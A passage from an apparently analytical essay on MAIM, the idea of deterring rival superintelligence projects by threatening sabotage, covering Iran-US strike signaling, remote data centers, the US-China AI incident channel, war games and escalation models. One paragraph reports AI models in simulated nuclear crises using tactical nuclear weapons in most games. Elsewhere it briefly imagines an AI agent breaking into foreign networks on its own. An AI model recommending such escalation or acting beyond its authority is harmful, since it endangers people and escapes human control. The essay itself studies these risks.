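| Target and weapon | Three nuclear sites, hit with 14 bunker-busting bombs and a salvo of cruise missiles | One air base away from residential areas, hit with 14 missiles, which Iran said matched the number of bombs |
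| Warning | None announced | Several hours' notice to Qatar and, according to Reuters, to Washington through two diplomatic channels |
| Forces held back | Large air and naval forces in the region that did not join in | No attack on other American bases, and no closure of the Strait of Hormuz |
| Private message | That Washington planned no further strikes and no regime change, CBS News reported | The advance notice itself |
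| Public statement | Trump warned that "many targets" remained, and his defense secretary said the mission was not about regime change | That the attack posed no danger to Qatar |
| Mediator | Qatar, which secured Iran's agreement to a ceasefire | The same |

The Americans had already moved most of their aircraft out of Al Udeid. One missile got through and hit a dome that housed communications equipment, but nobody was hurt. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire the same day. When Israeli jets took off the next morning in response to an alleged Iranian violation, he publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home.

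Iran's notice was the most successful of these signals. It let the Iranian government retaliate in front of its own people without killing any Americans, whose deaths would have put Trump under pressure to respond. Iran had also alerted Iraq in January 2020 before firing at bases there that housed American troops. That attack killed nobody, but more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. Even when both governments want to limit an exchange, people can die while their forces wait to see whether it is over. A few hours after the 2020 attack, Iranian air defense crews on alert for an American reply shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

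The effect of the American signals is harder to judge. They were inconsistent, because on the day of the strikes Trump also asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change in Iran. Iran still kept its reply small. Its leaders may have trusted the choice of targets and the private message more than the post. But Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses and killing its commanders, and the weakened country might have held back whatever the United States said.

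### Why the restraint did not last

Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran fired at Israel and across the Gulf, hitting Amazon data centers among many other targets, rather than limiting its reply to one base whose commanders it had warned.

The earlier signals had limited one exchange but had not settled the dispute that caused it. The ceasefire had no published terms. Before the June strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Afterwards, international inspectors could not account for all of it. Even if Iran had stopped its program, it could not have proved this, because it had shut the inspectors out.

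The assurance also lost its value. Israel attacked in June 2025 two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the February attack came while the two governments were talking again. American demands had also grown by early 2026 to include limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and Trump had threatened to intervene over the killing of protesters. Iran therefore had strong reason to think that q was nearly as high as p. Its restraint may even have made a second attack more attractive, because it had shown that the first one did the attackers little harm. Trump and Netanyahu would have had grounds to conclude this, though whether they did is speculation.

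The dispute over the nuclear program also continued after the second, much larger attack. In September, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing were both still calling on Iran to honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Trump raised the subject with Xi again in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

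This history matters for MAIM because its defenders chose the comparison themselves. In September 2025, three months after the ceasefire, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as analogous to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later, that campaign became a regional war. They could answer that MAIM calls for the verification that was missing in Iran, and that neither Washington nor Beijing would so readily resume bombing a country with nuclear weapons. The second answer is stronger, but it gives a nuclear power a reason not to start an attack and helps much less in limiting one it has already made.

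### What is harder when the target is computing power

Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a victim may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Computing power is useful for almost everything, whereas a uranium enrichment plant has one use and Iran's economy could run without it.

Two claims in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest that signaling limited aims would be harder under the paper's own proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents will turn capital into labor, so a country's stock of advanced chips may come to define its power. They also call the careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential. If they are right, a state that destroys half of a rival's chips also destroys something like half of a skilled workforce and part of the rival's means of directing its army.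 The attacker can say that it only wanted to stop an intelligence recursion, but a state that wanted to cripple the country would choose the same targets. The choice of target will therefore reveal less about the attacker's aims as AI becomes more valuable.

The victim would also struggle to show that it had complied. In November 1962, Soviet ships leaving Cuba uncovered the missiles on their decks so that American aircraft could count them, and Kennedy soon lifted the blockade. An AI developer has nothing comparable to display, because even if it switches off a data center, it may have copied the weights elsewhere, and its researchers can go on working with other chips. It could also resume later in steps too small to give its rival a clear moment to intervene, which is how Delaney thinks a project might expand in the first place.

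Even an honest promise not to strike again may not last, because a strike on computing power mostly just delays the project. Suppose each strike delays it by six months and the attacker wants a delay of five years. Without an agreement, the attacker would have to strike about ten times, and the victim can work that out. If each strike carried an independent 5 percent risk of general war, ten strikes would carry a risk of about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a limited strike is of little use without negotiations to follow it. The attacker's most honest message would be that it will stop if the victim accepts inspections and will otherwise strike again within the year.

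### Remote data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centers in remote places, so that a rival's attack on one would not endanger a city. They borrow the idea from *city avoidance*, the Cold War practice of putting missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. Delaney recommends the same to those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

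Building away from cities is practical for training, which doesn't have to happen near a developer's customers. Cheap land and power already draw some of the largest projects to the countryside, such as Meta's in Louisiana, though xAI built its first big cluster in Memphis. Fewer deaths from a strike would make it easier for a president to hold back, and an attacker that struck only an isolated site could point out that it had passed over easier ways to hurt people.

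A data center's chips are just as valuable far from cities, however, so a remote location doesn't ease the suspicion that the attacker wants to cripple the country. The attacker also sacrifices nothing by striking a remote site, because the victim chose the location. A strike that causes few deaths is easier to order, too. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome that if it made the threat more believable, but the data center's owner would not. A state racing for dominance would have little reason to cooperate by building in remote places.

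Remote sites in the United States also have a drawback, because the Air Force keeps its nuclear missiles in many of the emptiest parts of the country. In July 2025 two companies announced a data center near Cheyenne, Wyoming, that would start at 1.8 gigawatts. The base at Cheyenne operates 150 missile silos across three states. American officers who saw missiles heading there would have good reason to think the silos were the target. A site in rural Louisiana would be a better choice.

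### Separating destabilizing projects from ordinary services

The other remedy is to distinguish projects that threaten a rival from data centers that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections for this purpose, and compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. An attacker would then know which data centers to spare. They hope this information could keep a conflict confined to disabling AI projects.

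If both governments had a list of which sites did what, a victim could check within minutes whether the attacker had hit only the site it had complained about. This would give the victim more direct assurance that the attack had limited aims than remote siting does. Converting a site to ordinary service, under inspection, could also provide the missing proof that a project had stopped.

An intelligence recursion would be hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial use. It would consist largely of running many copies of an existing model to do research, and data centers also run copies of models for their customers. An inspector who checked only that a site was not training a new model could miss the most dangerous use, so he would have to know what the copies were working on. The arrangement also depends on goodwill that may disappear after an attack. The United States left the Open Skies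 Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, even though neither had attacked the other. Each had accused the other of violations for years.

### The US-China incident channel

An assurance has to arrive before the victim acts on its fears. In September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement.

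Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place during trade talks in the United States that September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, and that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the next session. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that meeting as due before the end of the month. Public reports do not establish whether it took place.

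The channel itself seems less advanced. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent described the two countries as still establishing it, so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident, which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

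The most obvious use of a hotline is for accidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by itself. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government, even with a hotline, would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The Moscow–Washington hotline shows how a government can reassure a rival with a message the rival can check. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and aircraft took off from an American carrier in the Mediterranean to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviets had ships nearby and could watch what the aircraft did. A government that had just bombed a data center could similarly name the one site it had hit and the places where its remaining forces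 would stay, and let the victim check. A state that had secretly corrupted a training run would have to admit the sabotage before it could reassure anybody, so it would probably send no message.

The AI channel also grew out of trade talks, while the people who would interpret incoming missiles work for the two militaries, which have separate lines of communication. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. This was its first meeting according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but its fourth according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from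 the talks included this.

Beijing has also cut such lines to show anger. It suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. UA.News reports that contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it. In February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on the day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, but the Chinese minister declined the call.

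## What war games, surveys and models show about climbing the ladder

No government has yet had to decide in peacetime how to answer a rival's open attack on its leading AI project. Researchers have therefore studied what people choose in imaginary crises, or modeled what a rational leader would do.

### When a state might attack to stop AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race to AGI makes war more likely. They listed conditions that push leaders toward preventive war and applied the list to three scenarios, without running a war game or a survey. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

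The list has four parts: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, whether an attack would prevent it, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state to get it to keep its lead.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Most discussions of MAIM assume instead that the laggard would attack the leader. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a laggard would have to risk war over a system that nobody has built. If they are right, the United States may be more likely to attack than China, and it also has the conventional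 missiles to reach Chinese data centers. Their estimate is hard to compare with the 42 percent chance of an effective Chinese attack that Delaney's figures imply, because Delaney also counts sabotage short of war.

Citing these findings, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns in *Import AI 430* (2025) that officials who learn how powerful AI could become may be more inclined to attack than officials who have never thought about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which reduces the risk of preventive war but may also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. That protection against war may already be weakening, since the US and Chinese governments now hold official talks on AI's risks.

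According to the same paper, it is hard to imagine a great power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but leaders might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They would be especially likely to do so if the rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves rapidly.

Leaders' beliefs about the first mover's advantage could therefore matter more than the advantage itself. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantage is easy to overstate, because armies adapt to what their enemies do and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a quick, decisive victory over a great power. Leaders who accept this have less reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language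 posting of another RAND paper's abstract, says that uncertainty about how large or near the danger is may either sharpen leaders' fears or discourage them from taking great risks.

### Games about AI rivalry

In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and have to recommend a response to an AI emergency. Girven presents the series as a way to get feedback in a field that is still largely speculative.

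*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying for anybody hoping for a carefully limited attack, because those procedures give officials time to check, for instance, what else a targeted power plant supplies.

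The series' Cyber Surprise exercise, published in March 2026, comes closest to testing the MAIM ladder. Players favored acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it. Both options are on the lower half of the ladder, roughly where Hendrycks and colleagues would expect players to start. But the players were advising the attacker, so we can infer little from their preference about how the victim would respond.

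Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran their exercise four times and found that doubt about who was responsible also influenced how players responded.

In Intelligence Rising, an older game, teams play governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time. They draw on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, which is a lot for this field, but "sometimes" leaves the rate of such attacks unknown. The result is also in tension with Burdette and Demelash's, because here the government that is behind attacks.

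The number of players can limit what a war game shows. Breakwater, which RAND published in April 2026, has two players, so no third player can sabotage both sides and let each blame the other.

### Models with no players

Some researchers use models instead of players. In one RAND model, states decide whether to accelerate toward AGI by weighing the perceived benefits of reaching it first against the perceived risks. The model treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

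*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds attacks to the choices. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The dominant equilibrium in Root's model is mutual sabotage, because sabotage puts a side further ahead if its rival leaves it alone and stops it from falling behind if its rival sabotages it. The option of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

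Root then adds risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. These risks could create conditions for cooperation because both sides suffer from them. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched also ended in mutual sabotage. But a model's equilibrium depends on the payoffs its author assigns, and nobody has measured what leaders think an AGI monopoly is worth.

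### Whether cyberattacks lead to force

There is much more evidence about cyberattacks in general, and it bears on an old dispute over whether governments react to the damage an attack does or to the means used. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) with survey experiments that described attacks to members of the American public and varied the means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when they considered the damage comparable. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list this work, along with studies of Stuxnet and the fighting in Ukraine, as evidence for a threshold between cyberattacks and other force.

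People with military experience have shown similar caution. Schneider reviewed six crisis games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun. They worried that using cyber weapons earlier would escalate the crisis, but they did not react strongly when the other side used such weapons.

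*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes crisis games combined with a survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred escalatory options. Participants playing Beijing tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments.

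The largest of these games dealt with a far more dangerous target, nuclear command networks. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had secret access to the enemy's network, some learned that their own was vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither. The researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about technology would make players strike first or restrain them, or whether certainty was the real danger.

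Players who feared for their own command network did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who trusted their access to the enemy's network, because they were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams with vulnerable networks also showed some interest in letting lower commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, which would make an accident more likely.

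Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, studied what happens when a cyberattack kills people. Participants played cabinet members in games at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that used three different adversaries. The players had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Because they were unsure whether a government was behind the attack, they responded more slowly and tentatively, especially in the game about Russia. One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action."

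### What carries over to an attack on an AI project

None of these cyber studies asked about a corrupted training run or a darkened AI cluster. The comparisons in the following table are inferences.

| Finding | Closest case on the AI ladder | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|
| The public supports less force after a cyberattack (Kreps and Schneider) | An open cyberattack that takes a data center offline | Leaders may think the project decides the country's future, which the public may not know |
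| Players wait for conventional fighting before using cyber weapons (Schneider) | A state deciding whether to sabotage a project during a crisis | Waiting lets the project advance |
| Confidence in secret access encourages attack (Schneider and colleagues) | A state that already has an intruder in the developer's network | The access threatens an AI project, and nuclear forces only if they share its systems |
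| Doubt about the attacker slows the response (Harding and colleagues) | Covert sabotage by an unknown state or a runaway AI agent | The victim may not even know that there was an attack |

The finding about confidence probably applies best to AI projects, because it concerns a decision that the MAIM paper recommends preparing for. A government that has spent years inside a rival's network may overestimate what its access can achieve, and attack when a less confident one would have negotiated.

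The finding that cyberattacks rarely provoke force applies well to low-level sabotage in a calm period. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that it would hold in a crisis. Cyber operations ease tensions in relatively peaceful times because they give leaders a nonlethal alternative to force, but in an acute crisis they create more opportunities for provocation and can make the situation worse. An attack to stop an intelligence recursion would by definition come when at least one government thought it was running out of time.

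The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed a stronger claim, that cyber operations give great powers "escalatory offramps" and help them avoid force. It called for rigor in judging what cyber capabilities do in competition, crises and war. Even if the claim holds for leaders who want a way out of a territorial dispute, an attacker trying to end an AI project may not accept a harmless cyberattack in place of an effective one.

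### A model of choosing a rung

A leader choosing between attacks has to compare the harm each might prevent with the war it might start. Let V be the harm a state avoids by stopping the rival's project, and q the chance that an attack stops it. Let W be the cost of a wider war, and r the chance that the attack starts one. Then

net value = qV − rW

All the numbers here are invented, with W set at 300.

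| | Chance of stopping the project (q) | Chance of wider war (r) | Net value if V is 100 | Net value if V is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.02 | 14 | 34 |
| Strike | 0.6 | 0.25 | −15 | 45 |

A leader who sets V at 100 would choose the cyberattack and consider a strike worse than doing nothing. One who sets it at 200 would choose the strike. The weapons, defenses and danger of war are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the leaders' beliefs about the stakes. The strike becomes the better option when V passes 172.5, which is 57.5 percent of W, the loss from the wider war. The choice is just as sensitive to W. If the leader raises W from 300 to 350, the cyberattack is again slightly better at a V of 200.

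In the model, uncertainty can also both restrain a leader and provoke him. Suppose the state would lose 200 if the rival's project is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. If the leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance the project is dangerous, V averages 100 and he chooses the cyberattack. He would have to be more than 86 percent sure to prefer the strike. But if he thinks the state would lose 1,000 to a dangerous project, a chance of just over 17 percent is enough for him to strike. Poor intelligence that holds back a leader who fears a serious setback may therefore not deter one who fears the end of his country.

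The best choice also depends on how many attempts the leader has time for. With a V of 200 and time for two attempts, he could begin with the cyberattack and follow it with the strike only if the project survived and no war had started. The chance of reaching that point is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78 percent. The whole plan is then worth 34 + 0.784 × 45, or about 69, compared with 45 for striking immediately. If he has time for only one attempt, the strike is the better choice, worth 45 compared with 34 for the cyberattack. A fast recursion could therefore make a leader skip rungs he would have preferred to try.

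Better cybersecurity can have the same effect. At a V of 150, the cyberattack is worth 24 and the strike 15. If better defenses cut the cyberattack's chance of success to 5 percent, its value falls to 1.5 and the strike becomes the better choice. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make American AI more resilient would avoid this only if it also lowered the strike's chance of success.

The surveys and games are most useful for estimating r for a cyberattack, which they suggest is low in calm times. They are almost no help in estimating r for a missile strike on a nuclear power's data center. The formula is also crude, because it counts only complete success, ignores the cost of the attack, and gives doing nothing a value of zero. A state that could delay a project by six months, or that expected an acceptable agreement if it waited, would need a more detailed formula.

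### What games cannot show

Players in a war game can recommend bombing a data center without risking retaliation against their own cities. This may make them bolder than real leaders, but it could also make them milder, because they have seen no bodies and face no voters demanding revenge. Survey respondents who choose to de-escalate are also free of these pressures.

In games about AGI, designers also usually have to tell players roughly what the rival has built, or the players will have nothing to decide. Real leaders and their advisers would argue over whether the rival had AGI at all, whether an attack could stop it, and whether sabotage explained a disappointing model. Supplying the answers may remove the most common reason for delay.

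Small samples are a third problem. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times. Even if all four groups in such an exercise made the same choice, that would be weak evidence about other groups, because this would happen about one time in 20 if each group had only a 47 percent chance of making that choice. A random survey of 800 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, but people who do small tasks online are not a random sample of Americans, and they have little in common with a president and his generals.

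War on the Rocks, a defense website, distinguishes exploratory games, which help people think about a new problem, from games that researchers repeat many times to draw inferences. Most AI games are exploratory. Even when a game is repeated, the results can depend on the research method. Researchers used a game called Signal and a survey to study whether low-yield nuclear weapons encourage escalation. The weapons made survey respondents more likely to escalate, but the effect was weaker among people who played the game. A survey on whether the public would support revenge for a wrecked AI cluster might likewise overstate or understate how readily the same people would retaliate over several turns against an opponent.

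AI models can easily generate many war-game moves, but they may behave quite differently from people. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models released in 2025 play both sides of nuclear crises, choosing from an escalation ladder that ran from surrender and diplomatic protest to full nuclear war. According to OODA Loop's *AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations*, the models played 21 games over 329 turns, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and never surrendered. The human players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

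Even among AI players, the result depends on the instructions. War on the Rocks describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, in which the AI players avoided war. They avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The result changed when the researchers explicitly ordered that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. A designer who tells one team that it must stop the rival's AI project may similarly decide much of the outcome before play begins.

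## Whether a declared ladder makes war less likely

A state declares a ladder when it tells a rival in advance which AI projects it would attack, and roughly how the attacks would worsen if the project continued. It can do this in public or in private talks, and it can leave some details vague. Hendrycks and colleagues urged states to "clarify the escalation ladder" so that nobody would mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja gave the fullest defense of that advice in September 2025, in reply to critics. Their argument has four steps:

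1. States will be tempted to sabotage a rival's project if they think it could leave them powerless, whether or not anybody has declared a ladder.
2. A victim can easily misread sabotage that it had no reason to expect.
3. If both sides know the likely steps, each can warn the other, pause and bargain before the worst ones.
4. Declaring the steps therefore makes war less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that without a ladder, there would be "unstructured preemption", in which states attack early and on poor information. They hope a ladder would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify, but they don't claim it would keep the peace indefinitely.

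The conclusion also depends on how a declaration affects the number of attacks. The risk of war is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that an attack leads to war. Suppose these are 20 and 25 percent without a declaration, so the risk of war is 5 percent. If a declared ladder cut the chance that an attack leads to war to 10 percent, the risk of war would fall as long as the chance of an attack stayed below 50 percent. If the chance of an attack rose to 60 percent, the risk of war would be 6 percent, and the declaration would have made war more likely. These invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to discourage dangerous projects, which would mean fewer attacks. They also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defense, which could mean more attacks.

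### Whether states would attack anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the temptation on the race to superintelligence, which would continue without MAIM. Few people regard building a superintelligence as a grave provocation today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders will be alarmed enough to strike. Training a model is now a normal business activity, while firing missiles at a data center is far from normal. To order a strike anyway, leaders would have to be very confident that the next model would decide the balance of power, and they might not become confident in time. Abecassis ends his essay for MIRI by asking why the United States and China don't already threaten or sabotage each other's AI, apart from export controls. Successful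 covert sabotage would be invisible, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Still, anyone who thinks the temptation is unavoidable should be able to say when governments will start to act on it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND (2025) object to the threat of sabotage on moral as well as practical grounds, calling it "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state that seeks total dominance is the one doing the coercing. Their reply works if the project is a bid for dominance. But a government whose companies say they are building better software would sincerely see the threat as the first hostile act.

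In a later essay of his own, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr makes a narrower charge that blaming the race also doesn't answer. He fears that MAIM would lock both countries into threatening war over ambiguous conditions. A leader who is privately tempted to attack can still change his mind, but once he has publicly said what he will do, he loses credibility if he holds back, even if the evidence about the project is poor.

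### Fewer surprises and more suspicion

A declared ladder would help a victim understand a real attack. If China had said for a year that it would disrupt any American intelligence recursion, a damaged training run would look less like preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. But the declaration would also make the United States suspect sabotage when there had been none.

In another invented example, one training run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons, and sabotage always spoils a run. A developer that puts the chance of sabotage at 5 percent beforehand should raise it to about 21 percent after a disappointing result. If a rival has announced that it would begin by corrupting training runs, the developer might start from 30 percent instead, and the same result would raise its estimate to about 68 percent. The declaration would probably cause more false alarms but make each one less frightening.

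Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks between governments to clear up such misunderstandings. Talks can clarify what a state objects to, but they are less useful for finding out whether it has secretly acted, because it would deny doing so either way.

### Whether the threat gives a rival reason to stop

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halts its program loses the same thing an attack would take from it. Suppose the program is worth 100. A state that halts loses 100 for certain. If it continues and faces a 90 percent chance of a successful attack, it expects to lose only 90, so it should continue.

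Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the rival doesn't have to give up its whole program. They would threaten only especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave the rival free to use safer ones. Suppose the recursion is worth 100 to the rival if it survives and nothing if an attack succeeds, while a slower program that nobody attacks is worth 70. The rival should then switch to the slower program once the chance of a successful attack exceeds 30 percent. But if most of the value comes from being first, the slower program might be worth only 10, and the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. The threat is therefore least persuasive when being first would bring dominance, which is also when other states have the strongest motive to make it.

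Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion through a checklist of seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to get the forbidden capability without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Two concern whether the rival is believably able and willing to carry out its threat. The penalty must also outweigh the possible gains, and the threatened state must respond to incentives.

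He doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, so he thinks the lower steps of the ladder would not outweigh the rival's gains, and that only the punishments at the top might. A rival that heard the whole ladder would have to plan for its worst step, so it might take a declaration meant to show restraint as a threat of general war.

Abecassis says one point in MAIM's favor is that leaders often avoid gambles that look good on paper, and that a government nearly sure to lose an enormous investment might not make it. But he thinks fear or ambition could also make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

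Hendrycks and Khoja respond by lowering the standard for success. They argue that even if a rival pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences, it will have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to stop will reveal its intentions. Other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The diverted spending would slow the project, but this doesn't show that war has become less likely. If those next steps are missile strikes, the ladder's main effect is to make them easier to justify.

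The RAND researchers also question whether either country could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. These claims are compatible because disabling one project for some months takes far fewer attacks than crippling a country's AI industry. But a long campaign against several companies could come close to the scale Mazarr describes.

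### Gradual progress and the moment to act

A ladder needs a trigger, and Mazarr doubts that AI progress will provide one. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to bring much greater gains in some fields than in others. Biology, for instance, is too complex for intelligence alone to give quick results, and factories need time to turn new designs into weapons. No single advance would then give one country complete superiority, and a rival would have no obvious moment to attack.

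Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

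The comparison with the power grid has a weakness, because a rival may not know whether the forbidden AI activity is happening at all. Everyone can see a blackout, so the only uncertainty is how large it must be to bring a response. Arnold adds that a state might spread false reports to make its AI look less advanced. If the rival had declared its trigger, that state would know exactly what to hide.

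But if progress is gradual, rivals also have less to fear. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article agrees that states would have less incentive to attack if they were confident that the gap between them would stay small. The gradual progress Mazarr forecasts would therefore make a ladder less necessary as well as less feasible. Gradual progress is dangerous when leaders expect a sudden jump, because they would be eager to act and have no clear sign to wait for. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality here.

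### When the two sides rank the steps differently

A warning works only if the rival thinks the next step is worse than the last one. The table below compares the MAIM ladder with how a targeted state might see the same acts. The last column is inference.

| Act | Place on the MAIM ladder | How the other side might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights | Alongside covert sabotage | Ordinary espionage, or a disaster if it expected the model to secure its lead |
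| Hacking a power plant and blacking out a region | Below any physical strike | Worse than a missile on an isolated data center, because millions of people suffer |
| Moving a data center underground | No rung, but a possible reason to threaten one | A sensible precaution |
| Starting an intelligence recursion | The act that justifies climbing | Lawful research by a private company |

The most dangerous disagreement is over how serious a cyberattack on a power plant would be. An attacker following the MAIM ladder would choose hacking over missiles to keep the conflict small. But the United States has left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so it might think the attacker had jumped several steps when the attacker believed it had taken only the next one.

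The last two rows of the table show a different problem, which is that the two states disagree about who escalated first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for superintelligence can itself amount to an act of war, and that hardening a project could look like a drastic escalation. A government that accepts this will regard its first cyberattack as a response, while the developer's government will regard it as the first attack and feel entitled to retaliate.

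Declaring ladders in peacetime could help, since governments would at least find out where they disagree. But a state planning an attack cannot decide alone how severe the attack is. Its rival would also have to declare how seriously it would take each act, and the rival would have an incentive to exaggerate. To discourage all intrusions, it would call even a minor one extremely grave, and the attacker would have to guess which warnings were sincere.

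### Running out of time

Hendrycks and Khoja write that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Arnold is less confident and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

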